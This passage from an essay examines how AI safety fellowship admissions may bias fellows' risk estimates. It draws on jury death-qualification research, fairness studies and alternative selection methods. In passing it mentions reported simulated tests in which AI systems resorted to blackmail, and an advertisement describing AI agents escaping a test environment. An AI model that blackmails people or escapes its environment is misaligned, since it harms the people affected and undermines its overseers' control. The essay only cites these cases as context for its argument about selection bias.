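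Using a general questionnaire that never mentions AI may therefore not solve the problem. It might shift risk estimates less, but a good score wouldn't show that an applicant who puts the risk at 30% would listen to a strong case for safety, or that an applicant who puts it at 1% would listen to a strong case for catastrophe.

Ambiguous wording may have a smaller effect with AI risk than with religion. Faith is often part of a person's family life and identity from childhood, whereas many fellowship applicants formed their view of AI risk in the past few years and may hold it more loosely. On the other hand, religious people took the psychologists' statements to be about belief in God even though the statements never mentioned God. Applicants to an AI safety fellowship can infer much more easily which belief the application form is about.

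### Jurors who would never vote for death

In most American states with the death penalty, the same jury decides whether a defendant is guilty and, if so, whether to impose a death sentence. Before the trial begins, courts remove people who would never vote for a death sentence, even if they could judge guilt fairly. This procedure is called *death qualification*. Jurors only have to be willing to consider the death penalty, not support it, which makes this about the nearest thing in law to an openness screen.

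The rule for excluding jurors over their views on the death penalty has changed several times. Until 1968, courts commonly excluded anyone who had scruples about it. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Witherspoon v. Illinois* that potential jurors could be excluded only if they made it "unmistakably clear" that they would never impose the death penalty or that they couldn't judge guilt impartially. Hesitant people could therefore stay. In 1985, in *Wainwright v. Witt*, the Court relaxed the standard to allow the exclusion of anyone whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their work as a juror, which makes it easier to remove people who are merely torn. Fellowship assessors must also decide whether to exclude applicants whose answers are full of hedges, though they seldom have a rule for it.

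Surveys suggest that 11% to 17% of people who could serve on other juries would be excluded from death-penalty juries for being unwilling to impose a death sentence, according to Thompson's *Death Qualification After Wainwright v. Witt and Lockhart v. McCree* (1989). One of those surveys found that this exclusion would remove about 15% of white people and 25% of black people, as Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification* reports.

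*The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict* (Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth, 1984) compared the people this rule keeps with the people it removes. The researchers recruited 288 Californians who were eligible for jury service, mostly through newspaper advertisements, and asked each of them by telephone whether they would ever consider voting for a death sentence. Of these, 258 said yes and 30 said no. The researchers had already turned away anyone who said they couldn't judge guilt fairly, so the 30 would have been accepted on an ordinary jury.

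All the participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of a real murder trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar. The prosecution's witnesses said they saw him stab downwards, while the defendant said the other man had come at him with a razor and run onto the knife. Before any discussion, 78% of those willing to consider a death sentence voted to convict him of murder or manslaughter, compared with 53% of those who weren't. The difference was still significant after an hour of deliberation.

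With only 30 people in the smaller group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 43 percentage points. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because nearly all earlier studies had found a gap in the same direction. In one, 211 employees of a company listened to recordings of two trials. The conviction rates were 45% against 33% in one case and 60% against 43% in the other. Another study avoided the artificiality of mock trials by interviewing people who had just served on real juries in Chicago and New York. It grouped their votes by how the rest of the jury had voted, as a rough measure of how strong the evidence was. In 10 of the 11 groups, jurors without scruples about the death penalty voted guilty more often than jurors with them.

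Two studies found no such effect. Cowan and colleagues object that one of them compared murder trials with burglary and robbery trials, which differ in many ways besides who is on the jury.

### How a view about punishment affects a verdict

Whether the state should execute murderers is logically unrelated to whether a particular defendant stabbed someone on purpose. In *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness*, Thompson, Cowan and colleagues (1984) suggest two ways attitudes to the death penalty may still affect verdicts. People with different attitudes may interpret the same evidence differently, and they may need different amounts of it to convict. In their research, people willing to impose a death sentence were more likely than others to interpret conflicting testimony in a police officer's favour. They also expected to feel less regret about convicting an innocent person and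 more about letting a guilty one go.

Goodman-Delahunty, Greene and Hsiao (1998), in *Construing Motive in Videotaped Killings*, showed 198 mock jurors real security footage of a masked robber shooting a shop assistant. The only dispute was whether he had planned to kill her. Although all the jurors had watched the crime themselves, supporters of the death penalty were more likely than opponents to see intent in his actions.

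The same could happen with experiments like the simulated blackmail tests that Anthropic reported. If a programme's openness screen favours people already inclined to believe AI is dangerous, it may also favour people who will read future experiments as evidence of danger. Its staff would then see fellows grow more worried as results came in, and might conclude that the results had persuaded them.

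### Whether a few exclusions matter

A rule that removes only 11% to 17% of people can't change the average very much. Given the 25-point gap that Cowan and colleagues found, the formula for exclusions implies that death qualification raises the proportion of first votes for conviction by about 3 to 4 percentage points. On a jury of 12, that is between a third and a half of one vote. This effect is too small to make these juries convict everybody, and the same limit applies to a fellowship that turns away only the most dismissive applicants.

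But juries reach verdicts by talking, and what they talk about depends on who is there. If 11% of the population would never impose a death sentence, about 75% of randomly chosen juries would include at least one such person. If 17% wouldn't, about 89% would. Death qualification excludes all of these people, which hardly changes the average juror but removes a point of view from most juries.

Cowan and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. They compared nine juries whose members would all consider a death sentence with ten that also included two to four people who wouldn't. They excluded another jury because one member, who had recently starred in *Twelve Angry Men*, dominated the discussion with arguments from the play. Members of the mixed juries were generally more critical of the witnesses, remembered the evidence better and were less satisfied with their juries. The comparison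 took account of members' own attitudes to the death penalty, so the differences weren't just due to the added doubters being more critical and having better memories.

Nineteen juries is a small sample, and two to four doubters is more than most real juries would have. Still, the finding about satisfaction is relevant to anyone who judges a fellowship by its exit survey. Fellows may well enjoy a programme more, but learn less from it, if nobody in the room thinks the whole subject is a mistake.

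A court could try to restore the balance by also excluding people at the other extreme. California removed anyone who would *always* vote for death after a conviction for a capital crime, and in 1980 its Supreme Court declined to strike down death qualification until someone had studied the effect of removing them. Surveys then found that only about 1% of people held that view, so removing them made almost no difference.

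A fellowship may look even-handed for the same reason if it rejects both applicants who are certain AI is harmless and those who are certain it will kill everyone. The effect of this rule depends on how many applicants of each kind there are. We can't infer the direction of that effect from the jury figures, because people who are certain AI is harmless rarely apply to AI safety fellowships.

### The Supreme Court's answer

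The Supreme Court considered the evidence in *Lockhart v. McCree* in 1986. Ardia McCree was serving a life sentence for murder in Arkansas. The judge at his trial had removed eight potential jurors who said they could never impose the death penalty, and McCree argued that this had left him with a jury inclined to convict.

The Court ruled against him. The majority criticised the studies but assumed for the sake of argument that they were right and that death qualification makes juries somewhat more likely to convict. It still found no violation of the Constitution. It held that a jury is impartial if it is made up of "jurors who will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts", whatever their mix of views.

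Thompson contrasts this with an *aggregate* view, which the Court itself took in 1968 when considering sentencing. On that view, a jury of twelve fair people can still be unfair if a rule has excluded other fair people who would have leaned the opposite way.

The majority also found it hard to understand how a jury could be biased if a rule had produced it but impartial if the same twelve people had been picked by chance. I don't think this argument works, because the bias is in the procedure, and you judge a procedure by what it tends to produce. A casino with loaded dice can't defend itself by pointing out that fair dice sometimes roll three sixes in a row.

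Which view is right for a fellowship depends on what you want from the fellows. If you want them to do honest and competent research, it may be enough that each of them is honest and competent. But if you want to use their average risk estimate as a guide to what well-informed people think, the individual view doesn't help, because selection can raise the average even if every fellow is fair-minded.

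The decision still stands. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* summarises the justification as the state's legitimate interest in having jurors who can apply the law at both stages of the trial. AI safety programmes can make a similar argument about what the job requires, because someone who won't think about catastrophe can't spend five months researching how to prevent it.

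### Questions that suggest an answer

Death qualification may also affect the jurors who stay. Before they hear any evidence, a judge and two lawyers question them at length about how they would choose a sentence. Jurors choose a sentence only after a guilty verdict, and Haney (1984), in *Examining Death Qualification*, argues that the questioning itself suggests the defendant is guilty.

Haney observed jury selection in more than 30 capital cases and found that court officials often slipped into talking as though a conviction were certain. One judge told a potential juror that "there are two parts to this case", although there would be a second part only if the jury convicted. Lawyers asked potential jurors to assume that they had already found the defendant guilty and then say whether they could keep an open mind about the sentence. Haney's explanation draws on research showing that people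 tend to think an event more likely after imagining it, since jurors who picture themselves choosing a sentence also have to imagine a guilty verdict.

In an earlier experiment, Haney found that people who had watched this kind of questioning were more likely to think the defendant guilty than people who had watched jury selection without it. They had also picked up a hint about which answer the court wanted, since they were more likely to believe that the law disapproves of people who oppose the death penalty.

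The transcripts show how this can happen, but not how large the effect is. Haney took them from four cases, chosen mainly because they were available. Judges usually tell jurors that there may never be a sentencing stage. Haney thinks these warnings have little effect because everyone then carries on as if there will be one, but the transcripts aren't enough to establish that.

An application form could have a similar effect. An applicant who spends an evening writing about how AI might cause a catastrophe has to imagine one in some detail, and may come away thinking it more likely. That is persuasion in the sense used here, and it would be easy to miss. If the essay raised every applicant's estimate by the same amount in log-odds, whether or not they got in, everyone would be more worried but the shift between applicants and fellows would be unchanged.

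The effect is probably weaker for a fellowship than for a jury. An application form doesn't have a judge's authority, and many applicants have been reading about AI risk for years. Newcomers are probably the easiest to sway, as they were at the Harvard event. They are also the most likely to guess what the organisers want to hear and write that, so the organisers learn very little from their answers about their openness or their risk estimates.

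### Two juries for two decisions

Critics of death qualification proposed a simple remedy that the Supreme Court had mentioned in 1968, using one jury to decide guilt and another to decide the sentence. People who would never impose a death sentence could then serve on the first. A cheaper version would have a few spare jurors sit through the whole trial. If the jury convicted, the court would replace anyone unwilling to consider a death sentence with one of the spares. A federal judge in Arkansas ordered separate juries in 1983. An appeal court agreed that death qualification was unconstitutional but left the state to choose a remedy, which it no longer had to do after the 1986 decision.

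The idea behind the remedy is to screen people only for the task that needs the screen. Researching how to prevent a catastrophe requires someone willing to take the possibility seriously for months, but estimating its likelihood doesn't. A funder who wants a good estimate could therefore ask a panel chosen without an openness screen, and let fellowships keep recruiting motivated people for the research. A fellowship might also try something like the spare jurors, by inviting a few doubters to its opening weeks of reading and debate without expecting them to stay for the project.

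Both versions cost money, and people with no interest in a subject may not think hard about it. Courts can require jurors to sit through all the evidence, but a funder would have to pay its panel enough to do the reading, as Open Philanthropy did with the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report.

### Where the jury comparison breaks down

Whether to execute a murderer is largely a question of values. A juror who would never vote for execution needn't have made any mistake about the facts, so there is no reason to think them a worse judge of whether the defendant is guilty. But someone who won't consider AI catastrophe because they think it's impossible has taken a position on the question at issue. Unlike someone defending the exclusion of jurors, a defender of the AI screen can say that the excluded person is wrong and that leaving them out makes the group's average more accurate.

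This reply works only if we already know that the doubters are wrong, in which case we wouldn't need the average. The difference also suggests that the link between openness and conclusions should be stronger for AI risk than for juries, because a person's view of how likely catastrophe is directly affects whether they think the subject is worth their time, while their view of the death penalty affects their verdict only indirectly, through their trust in the police or their fear of convicting the innocent.

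Values also matter in the AI case. Two people who both put the risk at 1% may disagree about whether a small chance of everyone dying should take priority over certain harm to people alive today. If a programme turns away the one who would rather work on present harms, it hasn't selected between those two on their risk estimates.

The other important difference is that courts summon jurors from public lists, so researchers know roughly the full range of opinion and can see what the screen removes. Many of the strongest doubters never apply to a fellowship, so its screen may appear to do very little because hardly anyone is left to exclude.

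Courts also exclude only a minority of prospective jurors for their answers about the death penalty. A competitive fellowship rejects almost all applicants, so even a weak preference for openness could have a larger effect there.

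## Choosing criteria that shift risk estimates less

A programme that wants to reduce this effect usually can't have both kinds of neutrality, so it has to choose which one to aim for.

### Why the two kinds of neutrality conflict

Suppose 100 sceptics and 100 believers apply for 100 places. All 200 could do the research, but only 40 of the sceptics and 60 of the believers are open enough for the programme. If it holds everyone to the same standard of openness, it admits those 100, and 60% of its fellows are believers. To admit 50 of each, it would have to accept 10 sceptics who failed the openness test and turn away 10 believers who passed.

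More accurate assessors wouldn't help. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), a paper on automated decisions, gives the algebra. Adapted to admissions, the share of a group that gets in is

(share open × chance of admission if open) + (share not open × chance of admission if not open)

Suppose assessors make mistakes, admitting 80% of open applicants and 10% of the others, whatever their views. They would admit 38% of sceptics and 52% of believers. This 14-point gap is the 20-point difference in openness multiplied by 0.7, the difference between the two admission rates. The gap would close only if the two groups were equally open or if assessors admitted open applicants and the others at the same rate.

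Equal outcomes correspond to what *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) calls statistical parity, where every group has the same acceptance rate. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) favors a rule closer to equal treatment, where similarly qualified people have the same chance regardless of group. It objects that equal rates can reward people for their group instead of their qualifications. The 10 believers who lost their places could fairly object for the same reason.

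The case for equal outcomes depends on what the group is for. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit network with its own jargon and a lot of influence on policy for its size, and saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. If a group like that advises governments, it matters that the people who would have disagreed are missing, even if the programme treated every applicant fairly. *Epistemic Norms* instead recommends publishing research in a form outsiders can check and challenge. That works for an experiment, but outsiders can check very little in an average risk estimate.

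The choice also depends on why only 40 sceptics passed. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that treating individuals alike is fair if the measurements are accurate, but discriminates if they are biased against one group. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) concludes that apparent disagreements about fairness are often about which of these situations applies. The early open-mindedness questionnaires were partly biased in this way. If 20 of the 60 rejected sceptics failed only because the question was harder for them, a better question would find 60 open people on each side, and the conflict would disappear. So a programme should try to fix the question before it lowers the standard for anyone.

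### The case for wanting people who care about the mission

Some employers have reasons not to want either kind of neutrality. In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities it especially wants. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) The team's members accept that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and the team says this shared mission helps it coordinate and get a lot done. It still reports significant disagreement about the best plan. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, is one of the two people Sempere's fellow forecasters kept hearing described as sceptics.

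Money is another reason to consider motivation. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that these organisations are small and can't match the salaries of big technology companies, so they look for people who want more from the job than pay. A fellowship may also worry that someone it trains with donors' money will take those skills to a company racing to build more powerful AI. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* pointed out that someone with little interest in the mission might do well in a narrow job, and that this experience could later lead another organisation to hire them for a role that needs judgement about risk.

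These are good reasons to select for motivation. They justify selecting on risk estimates only to the extent that motivation requires a high estimate, and an applicant who puts the risk at 1% can be very motivated. The post the commenter was replying to drew on eight responses from people who run AI safety organisations. Some put commitment to the mission first. Others thought that anyone willing to apply at current salaries had already shown enough commitment, and that testing for more would only lose good candidates. Nobody has systematically tested which side is right. According to the post, employers may also mistake a lack of knowledge for a lack of commitment, while people who know the vocabulary may be "performing familiarity".

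It helps if a programme is honest about preferring to hire people who already take existential risk seriously. Readers can then allow for that preference when they hear what the team's members think, which they can't do if the team says it selected only for open minds.

### Work tests without risk content

An applicant's view of AI risk can affect their mark on a question about it. They may find the question easier to answer, they may have read more about the subject, or the assessor may like what they say. A test that never mentions AI risk, such as finding the errors in an analysis of exam results, avoids most of these effects.

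Work samples are also a reasonable way to predict who will do good work. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.33 between work-sample scores and job performance. The figure is 0.42 for structured interviews, which ask everyone the same questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. A well-known 1998 review put work samples at 0.54, but Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overcorrected for range restriction. They also note that work samples suit people who already have the relevant training. For applicants who don't, GovAI's Washington fellowship uses an abstract reasoning assessment, which would be easier to keep free of views about AI.

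A neutral test early in the selection process may have little influence on the final decision. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag got full marks on MATS's coding test, but reports that most people with full marks are rejected and some with much lower scores get in, because many mentors give the test little weight. Those mentors choose by other means, which beliefs about AI risk can affect.

Long tests can also select for belief because they take so much time. yeedrag spent about 22 hours applying to MATS and about 60 hours on seven programmes altogether. Someone who thinks the subject probably matters will give up those hours more readily than someone who doubts it. Paying applicants for the longer tests would help, as GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* does for its remote work test. Applicants can also cheat by using AI. Google DeepMind has responded by allowing coding agents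 in all its engineering interviews, and it expects most candidates who don't use them to fail.

A work test can't show whether someone will take the catastrophe argument seriously, so a programme may still want to test openness. It can limit the shift in risk estimates by using openness only as a minimum requirement. In the earlier example with four equally weighted marks, the openness mark correlated with risk estimates at 0.6, and admitting the top 10% moved the centre of those estimates from 5% to 10%. If the programme instead rejected the least open 15% and ranked everyone else on the other three marks, the centre would move only to about 6%.

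### Openness tested on another subject

Suppose an applicant has to estimate the chance that a factory will fail its safety inspection, knowing that 20% of factories do. She then learns that a quick check, which flags 90% of the factories that fail and 15% of those that pass, has flagged this one. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 60%. If she stays near 20% she is ignoring the evidence, and if she jumps to 95% she is overreacting. The right answer doesn't depend on the assessor's opinion of AI.

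This is better than asking people how open-minded they are. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) suggest that few people would want to describe themselves as closed-minded. They also cite Janssen and colleagues, who found no set of statements in a 41-item open-mindedness scale that validly ranked people.

But openness varies so much by subject that someone can be fair about factories and stubborn about AI. Practice with Bayes' rule also helps on the task, and people who spend time on forecasting sites and forums like LessWrong are more likely to know the rule. They are probably also more likely to have met the case for AI risk. A programme could reduce the advantage of knowing the rule by explaining it to everyone first. It should also avoid long theoretical arguments as test material, because the concerned participants in the eight-week debate trusted such arguments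 more than the sceptics did. There seems to be no published evidence on whether people who do well on neutral tasks like this one also treat arguments about AI fairly.

### The best case for each side

A programme could ask every applicant for the best case that AI will cause a catastrophe and the best case that it won't, then add the two marks. Suppose an applicant who puts the risk at 30% gets 9 out of 10 for the case for catastrophe and 5 for the case against, while an applicant who puts it at 1% gets 5 and 9. Marking only the case for catastrophe would put the first applicant four points ahead, but adding the marks gives them 14 each. Someone who got 8 for both cases would beat them with 16, which seems right if the programme wants people who understand the whole dispute.

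Assessors shouldn't know what the applicant thinks. Removing names isn't enough, because people tend to write better when they believe what they're arguing, and assessors can tell the applicant's view from the livelier half of the answer. Different assessors could mark each half without seeing the other.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test, the *ideological Turing test*, in 2011. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he was responding to the liberal economist Paul Krugman, who thought that liberals could imitate conservatives but not vice versa. In Caplan's proposal, which Noahpinion's *Against the Ideological Turing Test* (2014) quotes, he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians. In a version for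 AI risk, the applicant at 30% would have to pass as a sceptic among sceptics.

Brand and colleagues used a written test to measure how well people can argue for a position they reject. They asked 600 people to give reasons for and against their own position on Brexit, Covid vaccines or veganism. Other people then rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An argument for the opposing side passed if that side's real members agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side. About 54% of these arguments passed for vaccines, 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

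By this standard, neither side of any of the three debates was clearly better at the test, and people who often researched the topic did no better than people who didn't. This suggests that the test needn't favour believers or people who have read a lot. But nearly everyone in Britain has heard both sides of the Brexit debate, whereas a newcomer to AI risk may have heard neither. A programme would probably have to give applicants some reading before the test.

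The comparison with real members of each side mattered. When the researchers counted a reason as passing only if the raters agreed or strongly agreed with it, 71% of the non-vegans' attempts passed, but only 32% of the vegans' did. The vegans' pass rate was lower because non-vegans were lukewarm even about the reasons other non-vegans gave, not because the vegans were worse at the task. Sceptics about AI risk may be just as hard to please, since they doubt the case for many different reasons, and a programme that ignored this would be unfair to believers.

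Passing may not show much openness either. On veganism, 58% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 56% of those who failed.

The test may also be too easy. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half of them were pretending. Readers from each party couldn't tell their own side's real statements from the fakes. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. If almost everyone can pass, the test can't pick out the most open tenth of applicants, though it could still serve as a minimum requirement. One reader objected that this wasn't a Turing test because nobody could question the writers. Caplan's version does allow questions, which might make pretending harder. The subject matters too.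 Econlib describes a 1972 study of students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War, in which each side rejected more of the statements that opponents had written for it.

Anyone can now get a chatbot to write both cases, so a programme would have to hear applicants make them. The ERA fellowship already has a suitable format, according to yeedrag. Applicants see a prompt, get 30 seconds to think, and record an answer of up to five minutes. None of these researchers used the test to select anyone, so its effect on the risk estimates of an admitted group is unknown.

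### Forecasting records

A forecasting record depends on what actually happened, so an assessor's sympathies can't affect it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so selecting the most accurate people should hardly have changed the average estimate. With 169 participants, a correlation of up to about 0.15 could have gone undetected, but even then, a programme that took the most accurate 10% would move the centre of the estimates only from 5% to about 7%.

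The choice of questions could still bias the result, though. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts also did better on three other measures of AI progress. The superforecasters came closer on the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. The AI experts had given a higher median risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters, so a programme that scored only the AI questions might have favoured people more worried about AI, and one that scored only the climate questions might have favoured people less worried about it.

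Short-term questions may also be biased. A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions overstate the skill of people who expect the world to stay much as it is, as the sceptics in the later debate tended to.

Few applicants have a forecasting record. A programme that required one would recruit mostly people who forecast as a hobby or a job, and their risk estimates may already differ from everyone else's. People can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions or copying the crowd's forecasts. A short forecasting test for all applicants would avoid some of these problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute has been working on one.

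### Paying people to study both sides

In the earlier example, an engineer who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% didn't study the case for it because she expected only 50 hours' worth of benefit from 100 hours of reading. If a programme paid her usual rate for 60 of those hours, only 40 would be unpaid, and she would start. So a programme could pay everyone who passes its work test to study both sides, then choose among them by how well they reason about what they have read.

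Assessors might still prefer conclusions they share, so they need specific things to mark. They could check whether an applicant summarised the opposing argument correctly, gave probabilities for the separate steps that fit their overall estimate, and noticed an error planted in each side's argument. A short conversation about the reading would catch applicants who were paid to do it but used a chatbot instead.

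Paying 200 people $40 an hour to study for 20 hours each would cost $160,000, nearly as much as eight of GovAI's $21,000 Washington stipends. Paying 60 finalists for 10 hours each at the same rate would cost $24,000. In the long debate between sceptics and concerned experts, the median sceptic put in 80 hours, which showed that doubters will do the work. But the organisers weren't choosing fellows, and no fellowship seems to have tried paid study as an admission method.

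Applicants' risk estimates might rise or fall during the reading. That would be persuasion, and a programme that wants well-informed fellows shouldn't try to undo it.

### Balancing by stated estimate

The most direct way to get equal outcomes is to ask applicants for their risk estimates and admit people from each range of estimates in proportion to its share of the qualified applicants. This works even if every other part of the process favours believers, because believers then compete mainly with one another. But it gives up equal treatment whenever applicants in different ranges differ in openness or ability.

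It is also the easiest rule to cheat. Suppose a programme gets 1,000 applications, 100 of them from sceptics, and reserves half of its 50 places for sceptics. A sceptic then has a one in four chance of admission, compared with one in 36 for everyone else, so applicants who learn of the rule have a strong incentive to claim to be sceptics. Proportional balancing weakens this incentive because it admits the same share of applicants from each range of risk estimates, but someone who expects weaker competition in another range still has a reason to lie.

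The programme could ask for estimates without saying what they are for, but applicants would reasonably guess that the number matters, and some would give the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Whoever collects the estimates should at least keep them from the markers. GovAI's commitment to bipartisanship in Washington is probably the nearest existing practice, but in its public criteria GovAI neither explains how it achieves a bipartisan mix nor mentions estimates of AI risk.

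### A lottery above a bar

In 2022 the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began awarding small research grants partly by chance. Its fellows decide which proposals are good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from those. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applicants reach the draw.

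A lottery makes the screen much less strict. When 60% pass, the selection intensity *i* is about 0.64, compared with 1.755 when only the top 10% pass. With a correlation *r* of 0.3, the centre of the risk estimates would move from 5% to about 7%, rather than to 10%.

The lottery also weakens the selection you want by the same proportion. Suppose scores correlate with later performance at 0.42, the average for structured interviews. The top 10% would then perform 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and the lottery winners only 0.27. A better question can lower *r* without this loss, so it is worth trying first.

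*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a plain lottery can reject a clearly stronger proposal and fund a weaker one. Many funders avoid the worst cases by accepting the top group, rejecting the bottom group and drawing lots only for the proposals in between. But *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that in existing designs, a tiny change in one review can turn a certain result into a random one. It proposes smoother lotteries as a remedy.

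Using a lottery to choose among nearly equal applicants does little harm to the quality of selection, since the small differences between their marks probably mean very little. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that even the best assessment methods predict performance only moderately well. Many of these decisions already depend on luck, and a lottery at least keeps the assessor's sympathies from influencing them.

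The British Academy's rule also changed who applied. The number of applicants rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the most recent round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated that the change brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian applicants. Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Their share of awards was two points below their share of applications before and after the change, so most of the improvement seems to have come from who applied. The figures cover ethnic background and universities, and it isn't known whether the lottery also attracted people with more varied opinions.

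### Separating motivation from belief

Asking for an essay about why AI risk matters favours an applicant who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% over one who puts it at 1%, even if both are equally motivated. A programme could instead ask both applicants, "Suppose you became convinced that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century was 2%. What would you work on?"

To assume a 2% risk, the applicant at 30% has to imagine being much less worried, and the applicant at 1% slightly more worried. Since both are now reasoning from the same number, any remaining differences should mostly come from their values, their interests and what else they could do with their time. The applicant at 30% might say she would move to preventing pandemics. The applicant at 1% might say that a 2% chance of eight billion deaths means 160 million expected deaths, and then describe the project he would start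 with. In that case, he has the more durable motivation for this job, although his own risk estimate is 30 times lower than hers.

She is reasoning sensibly if she would change careers when the facts changed, and a programme that wants good judgement should value that. The organisers need to agree beforehand whether they are marking the quality of the reasoning or the likelihood that the person will stay. Otherwise, two assessors will give the same answer opposite marks.

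Applicants can guess that "I would still work on AI safety" is the safe reply. A specific account of what would change in their plans is harder to fake. Past behaviour is harder still, which is why the employers BlueDot spoke to like career choices that reflect a person's convictions. BlueDot says these employers also see its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation. But because the course takes time, it also selects on belief about the risk. Someone who would spend up to 5,000 hours to find out about a real risk will take a 30-hour course only if they put the risk above 0.6%. There is no evidence yet on whether answers to the 2% question predict what people go on to do.

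### One question rewritten three ways

The form for the AI Societal Impact Lab's fellowship asked why the societal risks of AI are worth studying. Another form, the *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, asks which emerging risks applicants think are "most important to address". Both questions take it for granted that there are risks worth the effort. Here is the first one, adapted to catastrophe, with three alternatives:

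| Question | For the applicant at 1% | For the applicant at 30% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original:* Why is the risk of an AI catastrophe worth studying? | Has to explain why a small risk matters | Can simply say what she believes | Rewards belief directly |
| *Both sides:* What is the best reason to fund research on AI catastrophe, and the best reason to spend the money elsewhere? | Finds the second half easier | Finds the first half easier | A chatbot can answer it well |
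| *Fixed risk:* If the risk were 2%, what would you work on, and what would you do first? | Has to raise his estimate slightly | Has to set aside most of her worry | Applicants can guess the safe answer |
| *Evidence:* Here is a summary of an experiment on AI behaviour. What did it find, and what else could explain the result? | May be too quick to dismiss an alarming result | May be too quick to accept it | Shows nothing about motivation |

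The question about both sides is the smallest change and would suit a programme that can't redesign its form, as long as applicants can write more than 200 words. The question about evidence is the best for ranking applicants, because it is close to the work and an assessor can mark answers against a list of known flaws. Applicants should get two experiments, one alarming and one reassuring, so that the assessor can notice bias in either direction. The fixed-risk question works better as a minimum requirement. A programme could turn away applicants who can't describe anything they would want to do, and ignore small differences among the rest.

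This comparison comes from reasoning about two imaginary applicants, and nobody seems to have tested these wordings. A programme could easily test them by giving applicants different versions at random, as Pennycook and colleagues did with "beliefs" and "opinions".

### People who never apply

An admission rule can only select from people who applied, so even perfect balancing only reproduces the applicants' range of opinion. In the earlier example, risk estimates centred on 5% among applicants but 2% among the people qualified for the fellowship.

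Advertising the programme more widely in the same places would barely change this. Reaching different kinds of people would help more, because it could weaken the correlation between eagerness to apply and risk estimates. If twice as many qualified people applied, 10% instead of 5%, but the correlation stayed at 0.3, applicants' risk estimates would centre on about 4%. If the share stayed at 5% but the correlation fell to 0.1, their estimates would centre on less than 3%.

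Current recruitment often selects people in ways that shift risk estimates more. *AI safety is maturing* found through interviews that personal connections were the most reliable way into operations and management jobs in the field. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts. People mostly recommend people they know, and people who know one another through AI safety are likely to share some views about it. Cambridge ERA:AI asks the leaders of "relevant community spaces" to post its advertisement, which says that the next two to three years could be critical and describes AI agents escaping from a test environment in July. Sceptics may stop reading at that point. Offering the bonus and posting the advertisement through university departments of statistics, engineering or economics would reach more of them, especially if the advertisement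 described the work before the danger.

Reducing the time it takes to apply helps for the same reason that paying for study does. Pivotal has shortened its main form so that most people can finish it in under an hour, which matters most to people who aren't sure the subject is worth their time.

Low pay also selects on risk conclusions, since people who think the work is urgent will accept less for it. Programmes may fear that better pay would attract people who don't care. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested a similar fear during a national recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia, where some of the advertising stressed career benefits. Those advertisements attracted applicants who were less motivated to help others, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants were just as motivated as the rest,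 and they were the ones who got the jobs. They did better work, and child malnutrition fell by 25%.

The Zambian experiment varied career prospects and measured concern for others. It did not vary pay or measure beliefs about a disputed risk. A fellowship could run its own version by advertising the same places with two different notices and asking every applicant for an anonymous risk estimate. One notice would focus on preventing catastrophe, and the other on the training, mentors and stipend.

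## Checking a screen against a programme's own records

A programme that rewrites its application form or advertisements can't tell whether the change worked unless it knows what applicants believed before anyone assessed them. To find out, it needs to add one question about those beliefs to the form, have someone outside the selection team hold the answers, and do some arithmetic after offers go out.

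### Asking for the estimate and hiding it

The question should name an outcome and a date, such as "What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, before 2100?" Applicants should type a number, because a band like "below 5%" groups someone at 4% with someone at one in a million. The question should be on the application form, because a survey on the first day of the programme would miss rejected applicants.

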